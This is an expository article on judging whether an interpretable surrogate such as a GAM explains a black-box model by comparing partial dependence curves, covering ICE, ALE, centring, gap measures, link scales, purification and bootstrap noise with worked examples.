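# Comparing a black-box model with an interpretable surrogate by partial dependence plots, and what agreement shows

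## Black boxes, surrogates and the curves that describe them

A partial dependence plot is a graph of how the average prediction of a fitted statistical model changes as one of its inputs changes. Analysts draw such plots mostly for models that are too complicated to understand from their equations, such as neural networks or large collections of decision trees. They often draw the plots twice, once for the complicated model and once for a simpler, interpretable model of the same data, and take matching curves as a sign that the interpretable model explains the complicated one. How strongly a match supports that conclusion depends on what the curves average and how much information about each model the averages retain.

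### The opaque model and its stand-in

The operator of a city's bicycle-hire scheme keeps a table with one row per day. Most columns hold features (temperature, humidity, wind speed, season), which are the inputs to a prediction. The last column holds the outcome, the number of bicycles rented. A regression model is a rule, fitted to the table, that predicts this number from a day's features. Molnar's *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)*, a chapter of a textbook on interpretable machine learning, uses a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees. The forest can make a prediction for any day, real or invented, given its features. Reading the trees does little to explain that prediction, because it depends on all of them at once.

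Here, a "black box" is a fitted model that anyone with access can run but nobody can usefully interpret by reading it. A boosted tree ensemble (a sum of small trees, each fitted to reduce the errors of those before it) is a black box in this sense even if its owner publishes every split.

A surrogate is an interpretable model that stands in for the black box. An analyst can train it on the black box's predictions (a distilled surrogate) or on the original outcomes (a label-trained surrogate). Dandl, Biecek and colleagues, in *Model Interpretation*, use the word only for models trained on predictions, and warn that conclusions drawn from such a model hold only if it has high fidelity, meaning its predictions stay close to the black box's. In their example, a surrogate tree with two levels of splits agrees with a boosted model of credit risk on 271 of 330 held-out applicants, about 82%. They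 treat that as good enough to proceed, although a rule that labelled every applicant a good risk would have agreed with the boosted model about as often.

Henckaerts, Antonio and Côté (2020), in *When stakes are high*, use the word "surrogate" more broadly. They start from boosted trees that predict how many claims a motorist will file, in six insurance portfolios of between 67,856 and 677,925 policyholders. They use the boosted model's partial dependence curves to decide which ages, regions and so on to group together. The final readable model uses these groups as its categories, but it is label-trained, because it learns from the real claims rather than the black box's predictions.

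The readable model in these comparisons is often a generalized additive model, or GAM. A GAM adds up one curve per feature:

g(x) = c + s₁(x₁) + s₂(x₂) + … + sₚ(xₚ)

Here c is a constant and each sⱼ is a shape function, the curve that the model assigns to feature j. The fitting procedure learns the shape of each curve from the data, so a curve can rise, flatten and fall. To predict a day's rentals, one reads a height off each curve and adds the heights to the constant. If the constant is 4,500 bicycles and the curves contribute +900 for the temperature, −300 for the humidity and −100 for the wind, the prediction is 5,000. Because the model only adds these terms, it has no interactions, meaning that the effect of one feature never depends on the value of another. For example, ten more degrees add the same number of bicycles on a calm day as on a windy one.

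Often the sum gives a transformed prediction, and statisticians call the transformation a link function. For counts such as insurance claims, the link is usually the logarithm, so contributions that add on the log scale multiply the predicted count. For a yes-or-no outcome, it is usually the log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), where p is the predicted probability.

### Partial dependence

A GAM comes with its curves. A black box does not, and partial dependence is a way of making some. Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, introduced it in the same paper as gradient boosting, as an aid to reading boosted trees, and noted that it works for any black-box method. The difficulty it addresses is that a graph has room for one or two inputs and a model may have dozens. One can fix all the other inputs and plot the prediction against the one that remains, but the resulting curve generally depends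 on the values at which one fixed them. Friedman's proposal was to average over those values. Write f for the black box, v for a value of the plotted feature, and R for all the other features together. Then

PD(v) = E[ f(v, R) ]

where the expectation runs over the distribution of R in the whole population, whatever the value of the plotted feature. With a table of n rows, in which rᵢ stands for the other features of row i, the estimate is

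PD(v) ≈ (1/n) · Σᵢ f(v, rᵢ)

As a procedure, this comes to four steps:

1. Choose a grid of values for the plotted feature, say temperatures from 0 to 35 degrees.
2. Take the first value and write it into the temperature column of every row, leaving the other columns alone.
3. Run the model on all the altered rows.
4. Average the predictions, plot the average above that grid value, and go on to the next.

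A categorical feature needs no grid. To get the height of the "summer" bar, the analyst sets every day's season to summer and averages the model's predictions, and the plot consists of four such averages, one for each season. For numerical features, *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (Heiß, Bögel and colleagues, 2026) repeats earlier advice to place the grid points at quantiles of the data, which puts more of them where the rows are dense.

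For the bicycle forest, predicted rentals rise with temperature until about 20 degrees, level off, and dip slightly near 30. They fall once humidity passes 60%. They also fall with wind speed, except between 25 and 35 km/h, where the curve stays level and Molnar suspects that the forest had too few days to learn from. The level stretch describes the forest's predictions, and cyclists may respond to real wind differently. The temperature curve is computed by overwriting the temperature column, which is an intervention on the model's input, so the curve shows the causal effect of that input on the prediction. The overwriting also produces some odd rows, such as January days at 30 degrees, and the average includes the model's predictions for those.

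### The curves under the average

Without the averaging step, the calculation gives one curve for each row. In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2014) named these individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves. The ICE curve for 14 March shows the model's prediction for that day as temperature varies over the grid and humidity, wind and season keep their recorded values. The PD curve is the average of the ICE curves.

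A model small enough to work by hand makes the relation plain. Let the black box be

f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ + x₁x₂

and let the data have three rows, with (x₁, x₂) equal to (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 6). The product term is an interaction. For a row with x₂ = 1 the prediction is 2x₁ + x₁ = 3x₁, a line of slope 3, and the other two rows give slopes of 4 and 8.

| | ICE curve | at x₁ = 1 | at x₁ = 2 | at x₁ = 3 |
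|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row with x₂ = 1 | 3x₁ | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Row with x₂ = 2 | 4x₁ | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Row with x₂ = 6 | 8x₁ | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| PD curve (the average) | 5x₁ | 5 | 10 | 15 |

The PD curve has slope 5, which is 2 plus the mean of x₂, but no individual row has that slope. Only three of the nine predictions (3, 8 and 24, on the diagonal) are for rows in the data, and the other six are for combinations created by the overwriting.

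Grömping (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, derives the general form of the PD curve for a linear model with one product term. The slope of a feature's curve is that feature's coefficient plus the product term's coefficient times the mean of the other feature, so it does not depend on the correlation between the two features.

### Two other ways to average

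Many people's first idea of "the average prediction at 30 degrees" is a different quantity: collect the days that really were at about 30 degrees and average the model's predictions for those. This is the conditional-mean curve,

M(v) = E[ f(v, R) | X = v ]

where X is the plotted feature. It averages the predictions over the cases that actually have the value v. No invented rows enter, but something else does. Hot days are mostly summer days, so the curve credits temperature with whatever the model attributes to summer. Friedman considered this curve in 2001 and set it aside for that reason. The fault is the same as omitted-variable bias in regression, where a variable left out of the equation shows up in the coefficient of a correlated variable left in.

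Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed accumulated local effects, or ALE, to avoid both the invented rows and the borrowed effects. For a smooth model the definition is

ALE(v) = ∫ E[ ∂f/∂x (z, R) | X = z ] dz − constant

with the integral running from the bottom of the feature's range up to v. ALE averages the local rate of change of the prediction over the cases that have each value z, and then adds up those averages. The constant gives the curve a mean of zero. Tree models have no useful derivatives, so in practice the analyst cuts the feature's range into narrow intervals. For each row in an interval, one takes the prediction with the feature at the interval's upper edge and subtracts the prediction with it at the lower edge. The average of these differences is the step for that interval, and the curve is the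 running total of the steps. A day at 29.4 degrees moves only from, say, 29 to 30. Its season and humidity are the same in both predictions, so whatever they contribute separately cancels in the subtraction.

In the three-row example, the three curves rise by different amounts between x₁ = 1 and x₁ = 3. The conditional-mean curve passes through the real predictions, 3, 8 and 24, so it rises by 21. If the ALE intervals have edges at 0, 1, 2 and 3, each holds one row. The steps are then 3, 4 and 8, and the ALE curve rises by 4 + 8 = 12. The PD curve rises by 10. The conditional-mean curve is the steepest because x₂ increases with x₁ in these data, and the curve includes the effect of both. ALE differs from PD because of the interaction. The row with x₂ = 6 has a slope of 8, which ALE applies only in the top interval, while PD includes it in the average at every value of x₁.

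### Names that mislead

The literature usually calls the conditional-mean curve a "marginal plot" or M plot. Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018), in *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, remark that the name is counter-intuitive, since the curve uses the conditional distribution of the other features. PD uses their marginal distribution, which disregards the plotted feature's value. Apley notes that some people also call PD plots marginal plots, and gives gbm, a widely used R package for boosted trees, as an example.

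The term "marginal effect" can also cause confusion. Molnar's chapter introduces PD as the marginal effect of a feature on the prediction. In econometrics, a marginal effect is a derivative, the rate at which the expected outcome changes with one variable while the others stay fixed. In the three-row example, the econometric marginal effects of x₁ are 3, 4 and 8, while the PD curve is the line 5x₁. An economist who asks for the average marginal effect wants a single number, 5, which in this example is also the slope of that line.

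An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve shows how the model's prediction for one row changes as the plotted feature varies and the row's other features stay fixed, whether or not real cases have those combinations of values. Despite its name, it has little to do with the conditional-mean curve. Some software calls the same curves ceteris paribus profiles, which describes them better.

### What partial dependence gives back from an additive model

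For a GAM the calculation has a simple result. Put g in place of f and overwrite the first feature with v in every row. The term s₁(v) is now the same in all rows and comes out of the average. The remaining terms do not involve v:

PD₁(v) = s₁(v) + [ c + the average over rows of s₂(x₂) + … + sₚ(xₚ) ]

The PD curve of a GAM is its shape function shifted up or down by a constant, whatever the correlations among the features. The ICE curves are parallel copies of that curve at different heights. ALE also gives the shape function up to a constant, but the conditional-mean curve generally does so only if the features are independent.

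Friedman described the additive case in the original paper and applied it to survey data from 9,409 shopping-mall customers in the San Francisco Bay Area. Single-split trees predicted income about as well as larger trees. Because a sum of single-split trees is an additive model, the PD plots described each feature's contribution completely.

Analysts centre curves before comparing or combining them because of the unknown shift. Every uncentred PD curve has a mean close to the average prediction, so summing the curves for p features gives about p times that average, as Tan and colleagues observe. They subtract each curve's mean and add the average prediction back once.

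The result applies only on the scale where the model is additive, which matters when the model has a link function. Suppose a GAM adds up log-odds, and raising x₁ by one unit adds 2 to the log-odds of every case. A case that starts at log-odds of −2 goes from a probability of 12% to 50%, while one that starts at +2 goes from 88% to 98%. The PD curve on the probability scale averages these unequal changes, so its shape depends on the mix of cases in the data and no longer matches s₁. The problem is smaller with a log link, because the features' contributions multiply on the original scale and the PD curve there is proportional to exp(s₁), which is Friedman's second special case. Plotting both models on the link scale avoids the problem. Apley used the link scale for a single boosted model of 1994 US census incomes, plotting the log-odds of earning more than $50,000.

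### What a match would have to mean

Suppose an analyst fits a GAM to the bicycle data, lays its shape functions over the forest's centred PD curves, and finds that they coincide. The curves and a constant make up the whole GAM, so anyone who has them can recompute all its predictions. The forest's curves are only averages of its predictions, and as Goldstein and colleagues point out, no PD plot on its own can show additive structure.

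In Grömping's linear model example, the true model contains an interaction that an additive linear model fitted to the same data leaves out. The two models still have the same partial dependence curve for the second feature, 210 + 0.5x₂.

In the three-row example, the black box 2x₁ + x₁x₂ and the additive surrogate 5x₁ + 2x₂ − 13/3 have the same centred PD curves but make different predictions. Both models have a PD slope of 5 in x₁ and 2 in x₂; the black box's slope in x₂ is 2 because x₁ averages 2. Their average prediction over the three rows is also the same. The surrogate predicts about 2.7, 9.7 and 22.7 for the rows, while the black box predicts 3, 8 and 24. For a new case with x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, the surrogate predicts about 12.7 and the black box predicts 9.

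*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) proposes testing an explanation by trying to rebuild the model's predictions from it, which should be possible if the explanation describes how the model uses its features. Here the two models' curves are identical, and the rebuilt predictions are close to the originals for the three rows but well off for the new case. What, then, does an analyst learn about the black box when the curves match?

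## How the two sets of curves are computed and compared

What a match between two curves shows depends partly on how the analyst defines a match. The curves can look alike because the vertical axis covers a wide range, or look different because the analyst averaged the two models over different rows. A careful procedure removes these effects, so that any remaining gap comes from the models.

### The procedure

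1. Fit the black box, keeping some rows aside.
2. Fit the surrogate, either to the black box's predictions or to the original outcomes, and record which.
3. Choose one set of rows for the averaging and, for each feature, one grid of values.
4. Compute both models' PD curves from those rows on that grid, with all predictions on the same scale.
5. Centre each curve by subtracting its mean over the data.
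6. Measure the gap between the centred curves, weighting each grid value by the share of rows near it.
7. Repeat the exercise on resampled data to find out how much of the gap is noise.

Both curves have to be computed on the same rows because a PD curve depends on the data as well as the model. *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations* (Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a model that outputs 1 when two features have the same sign and 0 otherwise. For any positive value of the first feature, the PD is the share of rows in which the second feature is positive. If that share is 60% in one table and 40% in another, the same model has a PD of 0.6 on the first and 0.4 on the second, which could be mistaken for a difference between two models.

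They also prove a limit on such shifts. If no prediction is larger than B in absolute value, changing the rows moves the PD at any point by at most 2B times the total variation distance between the two distributions of the other features, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. For a model that outputs probabilities, B is 1, so the formula gives a limit of 0.10 when the distance is 0.05. The largest possible shift is half that, 0.05, because probabilities are never negative.

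Analysts usually choose equally spaced values or quantiles as grid points. Heiß and colleagues used 100 quantile points in their simulations and dropped the first and last because estimates near the ends of a feature's range are erratic. Each point on a quantile grid represents the same number of rows, so a plain average of the gap between the curves already reflects how the data are distributed. With an equally spaced grid, analysts need to add explicit weights to get the same effect.

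### Measuring the gap

Write PD_f and PD_g for the centred curves of the black box and the surrogate, vₖ for the grid values, and wₖ for weights that add up to 1. A natural measure is

gap = √( Σₖ wₖ · [PD_f(vₖ) − PD_g(vₖ)]² )

The gap between the two curves is in the units of the prediction, such as bicycles per day. Dividing it by the standard deviation of the black box's curve shows how large it is relative to the feature's effect.

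A correlation between the two curves is a tempting alternative, but it misses errors of scale. Suppose a bicycle model and two surrogates have these centred temperature curves:

| | 0° | 10° | 20° | 30° | Correlation with black box | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of days | 10% | 40% | 40% | 10% | | |
| Black box | −2,100 | −600 | +900 | +900 | | |
| Half-height surrogate | −1,050 | −300 | +450 | +450 | 1.00 | 497 |
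| Ever-rising surrogate | −2,250 | −750 | +750 | +2,250 | 0.93 | 450 |

Between 0 and 20 degrees, the black box's curve rises by 3,000 bicycles and the half-height surrogate's by 1,500. The two curves still correlate perfectly, because correlation rescales both to the same spread. The ever-rising surrogate's curve has the same slope as the black box's up to 20 degrees and differs only above that. It has a lower correlation with the black box's curve than the half-height surrogate does, but a smaller gap from it.

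The gap also depends on the weights. The ever-rising surrogate's gap would be about 650 if all four temperatures counted equally, and about 150 if only 1% of days reached 30 degrees. A small weighted gap can therefore hide a large error on rare days, which may be the days the operator worries about, so it helps to plot the curves as well.

Several published measures resemble this one. In *The Effect of Balancing Methods on Model Behavior in Imbalanced Classification Problems*, Stando, Cavus and Biecek (2023) tested whether rebalancing a data set with few positive cases changes what a classifier learns. They computed curves for the models trained with and without rebalancing on the same test rows, then took the standard deviation of the differences between the curves. This measure ignores vertical offset, and on a quantile grid it nearly equals the gap defined above. For the lines x and 1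 − x between 0 and 1, it is about 0.58. They then averaged it over features, which can hide a large disagreement on one feature.

Kobylińska, Krzyziński and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Rashomon Set Assists Trustworthy Explanations for Medical Data*, looked for the most dissimilar models among many with nearly equal accuracy. Besides distances between the curves and between their slopes, they propose a profile disparity index, which is the share of a feature's range over which one curve rises and the other does not. The index ignores steepness by design, which suits their purpose, but it would give the half-height surrogate a score of zero, meaning no disparity. Their measures also weight all parts of a feature's range equally, regardless of how much data each part contains, as does the integrated loss between two models' plots in *Automated Dependence Plots* (2019).

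Other comparisons use feature rankings or visual inspection instead of measuring the distance between curves. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) scores a surrogate by whether it ranks the features in the same order of importance as the original model. A surrogate can match that order even if its curves have quite different shapes from the original model's. *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (2020) overlays the PD curves of a scorecard and three other credit models and describes their shapes by eye.

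There seems to be no accepted threshold for how close two curves must be to count as matching. The Society of Actuaries' *Surrogate Models* notes that surrogates in general have the same problem, with no clear definition of a good one and no single metric that suits every case. An analyst can still compare the gap between the curves with the size of the black box's effect, the noise in the curves, and the differences among equally accurate models. *Analyzing the Temporal Factors for Anxiety and Depression Symptoms* (2026) draws PD curves for a set of equally accurate models and treats the regions where the curves diverge as unsettled by the data.

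### Distilled and label-trained surrogates

If a distilled surrogate's curves differ from the black box's, the surrogate has copied the average effect imperfectly. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) measures fidelity by the expected squared difference between surrogate and target over a stated distribution of inputs. Computing this difference requires no observed outcomes, and the result does not measure predictive accuracy.

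With a label-trained surrogate, a gap may come from an error in either model, and a match means that two fitting procedures found the same average effect in the data. A simulation in Cook, Gupton and colleagues (2021), *Explaining Machine Learning by Bootstrapping Partial Dependence Functions and Shapley Values*, shows how the black box can be the one at fault. They generated 3,000 observations from a linear model and fitted both a linear regression and boosted trees:

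| Feature | True slope | Regression, PD slope | Boosted trees, average PD slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 1.02 | 0.62 |
| x₂ | −2 | −2.01 | −1.55 |
| x₃ | 10 | 10.02 | 8.68 |
| x₄ | 0 | 0.00 | −0.01 |

The boosted trees flatten every real effect, partly because their curves level off at the edges of the data. If the regression were used as a surrogate trained on the labels, its curves would differ from the trees' curves even though the regression is nearly right. A regression distilled from the boosted trees would reproduce at least some of the flattening, so its curves would match the trees' more closely but show the real effects less accurately.

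In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) audit risk scores from models that they cannot run on new inputs, so they cannot compute the black box's PD curves. Instead, they deliberately train both kinds of surrogate, one GAM on the scores and another on the real outcomes, using the same rows and features. They then subtract one set of shape functions from the other.

The Chicago example shows why the distilled GAM and the label-trained GAM should be kept apart. The Chicago police published data with 16 features and said that their score for the risk of involvement in a shooting used only eight of them. The distilled GAM gave the other eight no importance, which agrees with what the police said. The label-trained GAM gave them some importance because they help predict shootings. Anyone who had compared the score with the label-trained GAM alone would have found mismatches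 on those features and might have blamed the surrogate.

The Society of Actuaries article treats similar accuracy as if it meant similar predictions. It fits boosted trees to French motor insurance data and distils them into a generalized linear model, a GAM whose curves are straight lines. Because the two models have nearly identical prediction errors, the article concludes that the linear model can replicate the boosted trees' predictions. But two models can be equally wrong on average and still disagree about many individual motorists, so only a direct comparison of their predictions could support that conclusion.

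### Putting both curves on one scale

A GAM for a yes-or-no outcome has shape functions in log-odds, whereas many black boxes, such as random forests, output probabilities. Even two curves from the same model would seem not to match if one were plotted in log-odds and the other in probabilities.

Anyone who chooses log-odds has to convert each prediction before averaging. For example, two rows with predicted log-odds of −4 and 0 have probabilities of 1.8% and 50%. Their average log-odds is −2, but averaging the probabilities first gives 25.9%, which converts to log-odds of −1.05. A forest can also output a probability of exactly 0 or 1, which makes the log-odds infinite, so the analyst has to cap extreme values, and the curve depends on the cap. Plotting both models in probability avoids these problems, but the GAM's curve is then no longer its shape function. Either scale is defensible as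 long as the analyst treats both models the same way.

Some scores are on neither scale. When Tan and colleagues plotted the Chicago police score against real outcomes, the curve was nearly flat up to a score of about 350 and then rose sharply. They learned a transformation that made the score linear in the log-odds of the outcome, and trained the distilled model on the transformed score. The COMPAS score, which US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, was already close to linear, so it needed no transformation.

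Whether two features interact at all can depend on the scale. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of Y = x₁x₂ with both features between 0 and 1. The product is an interaction on the original scale, but on the logarithmic scale it becomes log x₁ + log x₂, which an additive surrogate can reproduce exactly. A claim that a surrogate matches the black-box model is therefore incomplete without the scale.

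### Main effects that depend on a convention

Many readable models extend the GAM with pairwise terms:

g(x) = c + s₁(x₁) + s₂(x₂) + s₁₂(x₁, x₂)

The last term is a table or surface that captures an interaction, and people still call s₁ and s₂ the main effects. The trouble is that s₁ and s₂ are no longer unique. The earlier three-row black box, 2x₁ + x₁x₂, has this form, and for any numbers a and b it equals

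(2 + b)·x₁ + a·x₂ + (x₁ − a)(x₂ − b) − ab

The main effect of x₁ has slope 2 when a and b are both zero, has slope 5 when b = 3, and disappears when b = −2. The predictions are the same in every case. Whether an analyst finds that these main effects match a black box's PD curve can therefore depend on how the software split the function.

Lengerich and colleagues use a convention called the functional ANOVA to divide the variation between the main effects and the pairwise term. It assigns as much variation as possible to the main effects and the remainder to the pairwise term. This requires every row and column of the pairwise term's table to average zero, weighted by the data. Their algorithm, called purification, achieves this by subtracting the row and column averages from the table and adding them to the main effects.

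Suppose a model outputs 1 when two yes-or-no features are both 1, and 0 otherwise, with all four combinations equally common. At first the pairwise table contains the whole model and the main effects are zero. The row for x₁ = 1 averages 0.5, so the algorithm subtracts 0.5 from that row and adds it to the main effect of x₁. The columns now average −0.25 and +0.25, and the algorithm moves these amounts to the main effect of x₂. After centring, the constant is 0.25, each main effect runs from −0.25 to +0.25, every cell of the pairwise table holds either +0.25 or −0.25, and the terms still add up to the original predictions.

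On real data, the choice can matter a good deal. In GAMs trained to imitate the COMPAS score, purification considerably changed the size of the main effects. The distribution used for the weights also affected their size, and occasionally their sign. In a boosted model of 1990 California house prices, the table for latitude and longitude placed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean, and purification corrected this. Fitting the main effects before the pairwise terms reduces the problem but does not remove it. In a model of hospital deaths fitted that way, purification barely changed the age curve but visibly changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a kidney measure involved in many interactions.

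A simpler remedy for the comparison with a black box is to compute PD curves for the surrogate as well, instead of reading off its main effects. PD depends only on a model's predictions, so the curve is the same however the function is split into main effects and pairwise terms. If the features are independent, the purified main effects equal the centred PD curves. If the features are correlated, the two can differ, because purification averages the pairwise term over the cases that have a given feature value, while PD averages it over all cases.

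### How much of the gap is noise

A gap of 100 bicycles means little if the black box's curve would move by 200 when refitted to another year's data. Heiß and colleagues work out where such movement comes from. They take as the target the PD curve of the true relation between features and outcome, and split the expected squared error of an estimated curve:

expected squared error = (model bias + estimation bias)² + model variance + estimation variance

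Model bias is the learner's systematic error, such as the flattening in the boosted trees above. Estimation bias can arise when the rows used for averaging are not independent of the fitted model, for instance because the model was trained on them. Model variance is how much the curve changes when the learner is trained on a new sample. Estimation variance is how much the curve changes when the model stays fixed and only the rows used for averaging change.

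The variance of a PD estimate at a given point is the variance of the predictions across rows divided by the number of rows, n. Once the curves are centred, only interactions between the plotted feature and other features contribute to this variance, because without them the ICE curves are parallel and any sample of rows gives the same centred curve.

A purely additive surrogate therefore has no estimation variance on its additive scale, so this kind of noise in the gap comes entirely from the black box. In the three-row example, the surrogate's slope in x₁ is 5 whichever rows are used, while the black box's PD slope is 2 plus the mean of x₂ in those rows. If x₂ takes the values 1, 2 and 6 equally often, the standard error of the black box's slope is about 0.02 with 10,000 rows and 0.22 with 100, and the latter is too large to distinguish a slope of 5 from one of 5.2.

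ALE needs more data than PD because each step of the curve uses only the rows in one interval. With n rows split into K intervals holding equal numbers of rows, the estimation variance scales roughly with K/n. For example, with 1,000 rows and 100 intervals, each step uses ten rows, while PD uses all 1,000 at every point. Empty intervals also add bias.

Heiß and colleagues tested the theory on three simulated data sets, one of them with strongly correlated features. They fitted GAMs with pairwise terms and boosted trees, each in a well-tuned and a deliberately overfitted version, on 1,250 or 10,000 rows. They estimated the curves on the training rows, on a 20% validation set, and by five-fold cross-validation. Cross-validation fits five models, estimates each model's curve on the fold left out of its training, and averages the five curves.

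In the simulations, computing the curves on the training rows added negligible bias, even for overfitted models. This gives little support to practitioners, who often avoid those rows for fear of overfitting. The small size of the validation set did more harm, especially to ALE. For one feature in an overfitted boosted model, the total variance of the PD curve was 0.086 on the training rows, 0.112 on the validation set and 0.046 with cross-validation. For ALE, the variances were 1.02, 4.66 and 0.66. On the training rows, the choice of rows accounted for only 0.003 of the PD variance, so nearly all of it came from refitting the model.

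They advise using the training data, or cross-validation if the model may be overfitted. But when comparing a surrogate with one particular black box, the averaged cross-validation curve describes five refitted models rather than the one in use. The training rows, or all available rows, are then the better choice for the curves. Measuring fidelity still requires held-out data.

Model bias shrinks slowly with more data and may never disappear. Liu, Mukherjee and colleagues (2022), in *Performance and Interpretability Comparisons of Supervised Machine Learning Algorithms*, compared PD curves with the known true effects for boosted trees, random forests and neural networks, on samples of 50,000 and 500,000. All three showed some bias even when the features were uncorrelated. The bias was smaller in the larger samples but remained a concern, and it was worse for yes-or-no outcomes. The tree-based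 models tended to flatten effects in the tails. This flattening is an obvious possible cause when a label-trained GAM and a boosted model disagree only at the ends of a feature's range.

### Bootstrap bands

A bootstrap band is the usual way to show the variance. Cook and colleagues resample the rows with replacement, refit the model, recompute the PD curve, and repeat this many times. The band runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the resulting curves at each grid value. For a linear regression, the procedure gives almost the same standard errors as the textbook formula. It is slow for large models, although the refits can run in parallel.

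A single band for the difference between the two models' curves tests agreement better than a separate band for each model. It is computed by refitting both models on each resample and subtracting one centred curve from the other. Separate bands are a poor test because both models are trained on the same rows, so their curves tend to move together from one resample to the next, and the bands can overlap even when one curve lies above the other in every resample. Tan and colleagues compute a band for the difference between their two GAMs with a variant of the bootstrap, and count a difference as real where the band excludes zero.

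Which models to refit depends on the question. To learn whether the two methods would agree on new data from the same source, the analyst needs to refit both models. If the question is whether this surrogate matches the black box already in service, the black box should stay fixed, as should the surrogate if it is final. When both are fixed, only the rows used for averaging vary, and the band will usually be much narrower. The band doesn't include model bias in either case, so it can exclude the true curve altogether.

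## The case for reading agreement as support for the surrogate

If an analyst has followed the procedure and the remaining gap between the two sets of curves is no larger than the noise, the most favourable reading is that the surrogate gives a fair account of how the black box uses each feature. The argument for this reading starts from the facts that partial dependence recovers the curves of an additive model and that distillation produces its curves by a different method. Experiments on models with known properties support the reading, and insurers' attempts to build tariffs from PD curves give it some practical support.

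### Why a match counts as evidence

If the black box is additive, its centred PD curves are its shape functions. A distilled GAM that fits well must have the same functions, as long as no feature is redundant given the others, because no other sum of centred curves reproduces the predictions. A mismatch then means that either the black box contains interactions or the surrogate fits badly.

Few fitted models are exactly additive, but the result holds approximately for models that are close to additive. Friedman notes in *Greedy Function Approximation* that the closer a model's dependence on a feature is to additive or multiplicative, the more completely the PD curve captures that feature's influence.

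A match is stronger evidence that the black box is close to additive when fewer non-additive models would also match. Suppose an analyst gives a 50% chance that the black box is close to additive, and is certain that an additive one would match. If 40% of non-additive models would also match, a match raises the probability of additivity from 50% to 71%. If 90% would, a match raises it only to 53%.

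We can hope for few accidental matches because the two methods work so differently. PD averages predictions over altered rows without fitting anything, while distillation fits a sum of curves to predictions on real rows only. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, an earlier version of the paper on additive explanations, point out that their method needs the network only to label a training set, with no repeated probing. For a table of 10,000 rows and a grid of 100 values, distillation therefore needs 10,000 predictions in total, while PD needs a million for each feature.

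The two methods also tend to go wrong for different reasons. PD can mislead when overwriting a feature's values creates rows unlike any in the training data. A distilled GAM can mislead when fitting smooths away a sharp step or wrongly divides an effect between two correlated features. Such errors would usually distort only one of the two curves, so agreement between the curves makes these errors less likely.

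### A test with a known answer

Tan and colleagues checked the two methods on a function they had written themselves:

F₁ = 3x₁ + x₂³ − π^x₃ + exp(−2x₄²) + 1/(2 + |x₅|) + x₆ log|x₆| + √(2|x₇|) + max(0, x₇) + x₈⁴ + 2cos(πx₈)

The function F₁ is strongly curved but has no interactions. The dataset contains 50,000 samples of ten independent features, each uniform between −1 and 1, and two of the features have no effect on F₁. Two neural networks were trained to predict F₁, one with two hidden layers of 512 units each and the other with a single hidden layer of 8 units. For comparison, a GAM was also trained directly on the true values.

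| | Error of the model | Error of its distilled GAM | Error of its summed PD curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger network | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Smaller network | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| GAM trained on the labels | 0.02 | | |

All errors are root-mean-square distances from the true values. The standard deviation of F₁ is about 2.4, so even the smaller network accounts for about 96% of its variation.

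The label-trained GAM is a control. Its error of 0.02 shows that a sum of curves can represent this function almost perfectly, so if a distilled curve misses a bend in the true function, the mistake probably comes from the network rather than the form of the surrogate. The larger network's distilled curves follow the true function closely but miss some of its more complicated parts, and the smaller network's curves are cruder. For each network, the PD curves resemble the distilled ones in shape and accuracy, so the two methods reproduce the same mistakes.

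The curves of the two networks were visibly different even though the data were identical. This counts against the natural suspicion that surrogates describe the data and would look much the same whatever model they were distilled from.

The larger network's distilled GAM is slightly more accurate than the network. A neural network combines all its inputs in every layer, so it introduces small interactions that F₁ does not have, and an additive student cannot copy them. The earlier version of the paper gives the distance between the larger network and its distilled GAM as 0.08. The squares of the GAM's error and this distance add up to roughly the square of the network's error: 0.12² + 0.08² is 0.021, and 0.14² is 0.020. By this estimate, about two-thirds of the network's squared error comes from misshapen curves, which appear in the plots, and a third from spurious interactions, which do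 not.

In that earlier version, Tan and colleagues also used the curves to predict where the networks would be more or less accurate. If the curves describe the larger network, it should do worse at points where its curves depart from the true ones, such as x₄ = 0 or x₆ = 0.3. Its error at such points was 0.17, compared with 0.14 overall. For the smaller network, they checked points where its curves match the true ones, and the error there was 0.42, compared with 0.48 overall (0.46 in the later version). The differences are modest but in the predicted direction, and they concern the networks' predictions, not just the look of the plots.

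The experiment was an easy test in one respect, because the features were independent, the target was additive, and both networks learned nearly additive functions. The distilled GAMs reproduced more than 99% of the variation in the networks' predictions. This is good evidence that PD and distillation agree, and are right, when the black box is nearly additive, but it doesn't show how often they agree on black boxes that aren't.

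### Cut-points hidden in the inputs

A test on medical records makes it harder to argue that distilled curves merely reflect the data. Medical experts often convert a continuous measurement into ranges, such as normal temperature, mild fever and high fever. Tan and colleagues trained a network on such ranges to predict pneumonia outcomes, using records with 46 features on 14,199 patients. They then distilled the network into a GAM that received the original continuous measurements and the network's outputs, but no information about where the ranges began and ended.

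The surrogate's curves for blood oxygen and respiration rate recovered the expected ranges, with steps at the cut-points between them. A patient's real risk has no reason to jump at a cut-point that an expert chose for convenience, so the steps must come from the network's inputs. This test did not include PD curves, but they would have to show the same steps, because every value within a range gives the network the same input and its prediction cannot change until the overwritten value crosses a cut-point. The evidence is a visual comparison for only two features, and comparing more features would strengthen it.

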